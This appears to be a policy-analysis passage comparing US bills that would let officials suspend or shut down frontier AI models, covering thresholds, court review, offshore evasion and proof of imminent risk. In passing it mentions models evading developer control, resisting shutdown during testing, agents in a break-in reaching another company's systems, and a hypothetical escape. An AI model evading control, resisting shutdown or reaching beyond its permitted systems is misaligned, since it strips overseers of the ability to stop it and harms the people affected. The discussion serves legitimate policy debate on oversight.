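The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would give the government the broadest power. The House text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is a present or impending risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident by helping with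 a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on only a preliminary determination. The company could get a hearing at the Commerce Department, but until the Secretary issued a final order, it could bring only constitutional claims in court. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Together, a provisional and a final order could stop a training run for 135 days unless a court stepped in after the first 45. For the unsold model, a 135-day stop would cost about $130 million in idle chips. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean ten years in prison.

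An order would also cover versions the company made by fine-tuning the dangerous model, and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by distilling the model and renaming the copy.

The bill has two gaps. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, but the Secretary could issue orders only about development, deployment and internal use. If the danger were that somebody might steal a model that nobody was using, the Secretary might have no activity to suspend. The second gap is that the Secretary might learn of a danger at a smaller firm only after an incident. Orders could apply to any company that trains a model above the compute threshold, including the firm with the unsold model. But the licensed evaluators who must report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours would work only at companies with more than $5 billion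 in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop running a system or shut it down, but only after an incident, such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people. The bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computation to develop, and only if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would not cover an unsold model, although officials would have to update these definitions every year and might try to extend them. Violating an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

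The bill does not mention training. An order to stop running a model would still interrupt reinforcement learning, which depends on the model attempting tasks, but pre-training could continue.

The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't count incidents during structured testing. This is a serious weakness, because a company is most likely to discover during testing that its model resists shutdown. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would have counted, because it began in a test but reached another company's systems, and the model with the broadest confirmed role was for internal use only. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu argue that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. That is a fair point, especially since California dropped the shutdown requirement when it moved from SB 1047 to SB 53.

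Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill but have not published its text. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a plan to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a release. The article does not mention a power to stop internal use or training.

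Anthropic's draft bill became public on 16 October 2026, when Politico reported that the company had been showing it to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to issue the order.

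The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. If the judge's power covers only release and use, as reports describe, nobody in the federal government could stop a training run because it was dangerous. The FRONTIER Act also bars other agencies, and even the President, from acting because of imminent catastrophic risk, but it gives the Commerce Secretary power over development. Under either proposal, an administration could try to repeat the June directive by giving a different reason.

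| Proposal | What the government could stop | Condition | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Development, internal use, deployment | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, with court review of final orders | In House committee, with Trahan rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Running or offering a large commercial system | An incident outside testing | Homeland Security Secretary, with court review | Introduced in July, and Lieu plans to push it in the next Congress |
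| Senate draft | Release | Not settled | Commerce Secretary and perhaps federal courts | No public text, talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use | Imminent risk from one of three causes | One federal court, at Commerce's request | Private draft, which Anthropic has said it will revise |

The FRONTIER Act has made the most progress, though not much. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 co-sponsors from both parties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict and require audits of the use of AI to build new models. Cruz and Klobuchar ruled out committee action before the November election, according to *Bipartisan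 AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Cruz says he hopes for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI companies. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

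### Criticism of Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's own bill would regulate only a few companies, including Anthropic. Many safety advocates reacted angrily. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that they argued the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Ben Lorica, who is generally cautious about new AI regulation, made a broader objection in early November. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) argues that laboratories should not write their own rules, although regulators will need their technical advice. A month before the leak, ARI (2026) published a coalition letter to the Senate that asked Congress to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards.

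The draft is also weaker than what Anthropic's chief executive asked for in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's view that model releases should be "blocked or reversed" if the models do not meet high safety standards. Failing to meet the standard would be enough for the government to act under his proposal, while the draft would also require it to show that a disaster was imminent.

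Anthropic replied that the draft reflects the framework it published in June and would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". After the criticism, it said it would revise the text. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

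Bullock's comparison seems right. The draft is weaker because it recognises fewer causes of harm and requires a judge's order before anything stops. The casualty and damage figures do not explain the difference, since both proposals use them. CSIS finds similarly high thresholds in all the American frontier bills it compared, while the EU also counts infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm.

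The argument for involving a judge is reasonable. Without one, a Commerce Secretary could use a safety order to punish a company the President dislikes, and the company could lose 45 days before a court heard its case. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and cut off its models in June. A bill could involve a judge without making the government wait for a full trial, because courts can issue urgent orders within hours or days, and the bill could let a judge approve a short suspension before hearing from the company.

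The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. California might then lose its power to fine a company for breaking its own framework, while the federal government would gain a power it could use only in extreme cases. In its letter, ARI asks Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed, which is close to what Trahan now proposes.

### Moving abroad

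A company ordered to stop might try to continue in another country. The FRONTIER Act would bind the company's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helped them continue. A firm that sent its model weights to a subsidiary in Singapore would still be violating the order, and the Justice Department could pursue its money and executives in the United States. The department could do much less to a foreign buyer with no staff or property in the country.

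A finished model is easy to move abroad because it is only a file, but a training run is harder to move because the company needs about 20,000 chips at the destination. The United States has some control over those chips through its export rules. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. A similar rule could deny chips to a company that had left to avoid an order. It would not help much against a company that already had its chips abroad, or one that needed only a few hundred for further training.

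The EU has less control over internal use, because a company based elsewhere only has to block access from its European offices.

### Proving a case before harm occurs

The main American proposals would let the government order a stop only after an incident or if it shows that a disaster is imminent. Waiting for an incident is the easier rule to apply, but the order may come too late. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The Hugging Face break-in is one of those incidents, so to order a stop after it, the government would have had to argue from what the agents might do next.

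Imminence is a poor test for risks that are serious but unlikely in any given week. Suppose evaluators think the unsold model has a 5% chance each year of escaping and causing $10 billion in damage, and that a 45-day halt would let the firm fix the fault. The halt would be worthwhile, because it would cost about $43 million and prevent expected damage of $500 million a year, but a judge might well refuse to call a 5% annual chance imminent.

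Uncertainty about capabilities makes an imminent danger harder to prove. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm Astra's Critical rating. For most of that time, a government that had to prove an imminent danger would have had a weak case, even with all of OpenAI's evidence.

It is much easier to prove that a company skipped a required step. The ARI letter calls for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Lorica thinks it would be practical, at least in principle, to require an evaluation before a company uses a model to develop its successor, though he asks who would set the criteria and judge the result. If a law made such an evaluation a condition of internal use, the government could use login records to show that engineers had used the model before the evaluation, without having to predict a disaster. The company's best remaining defence would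 be that the engineers were only testing the model.
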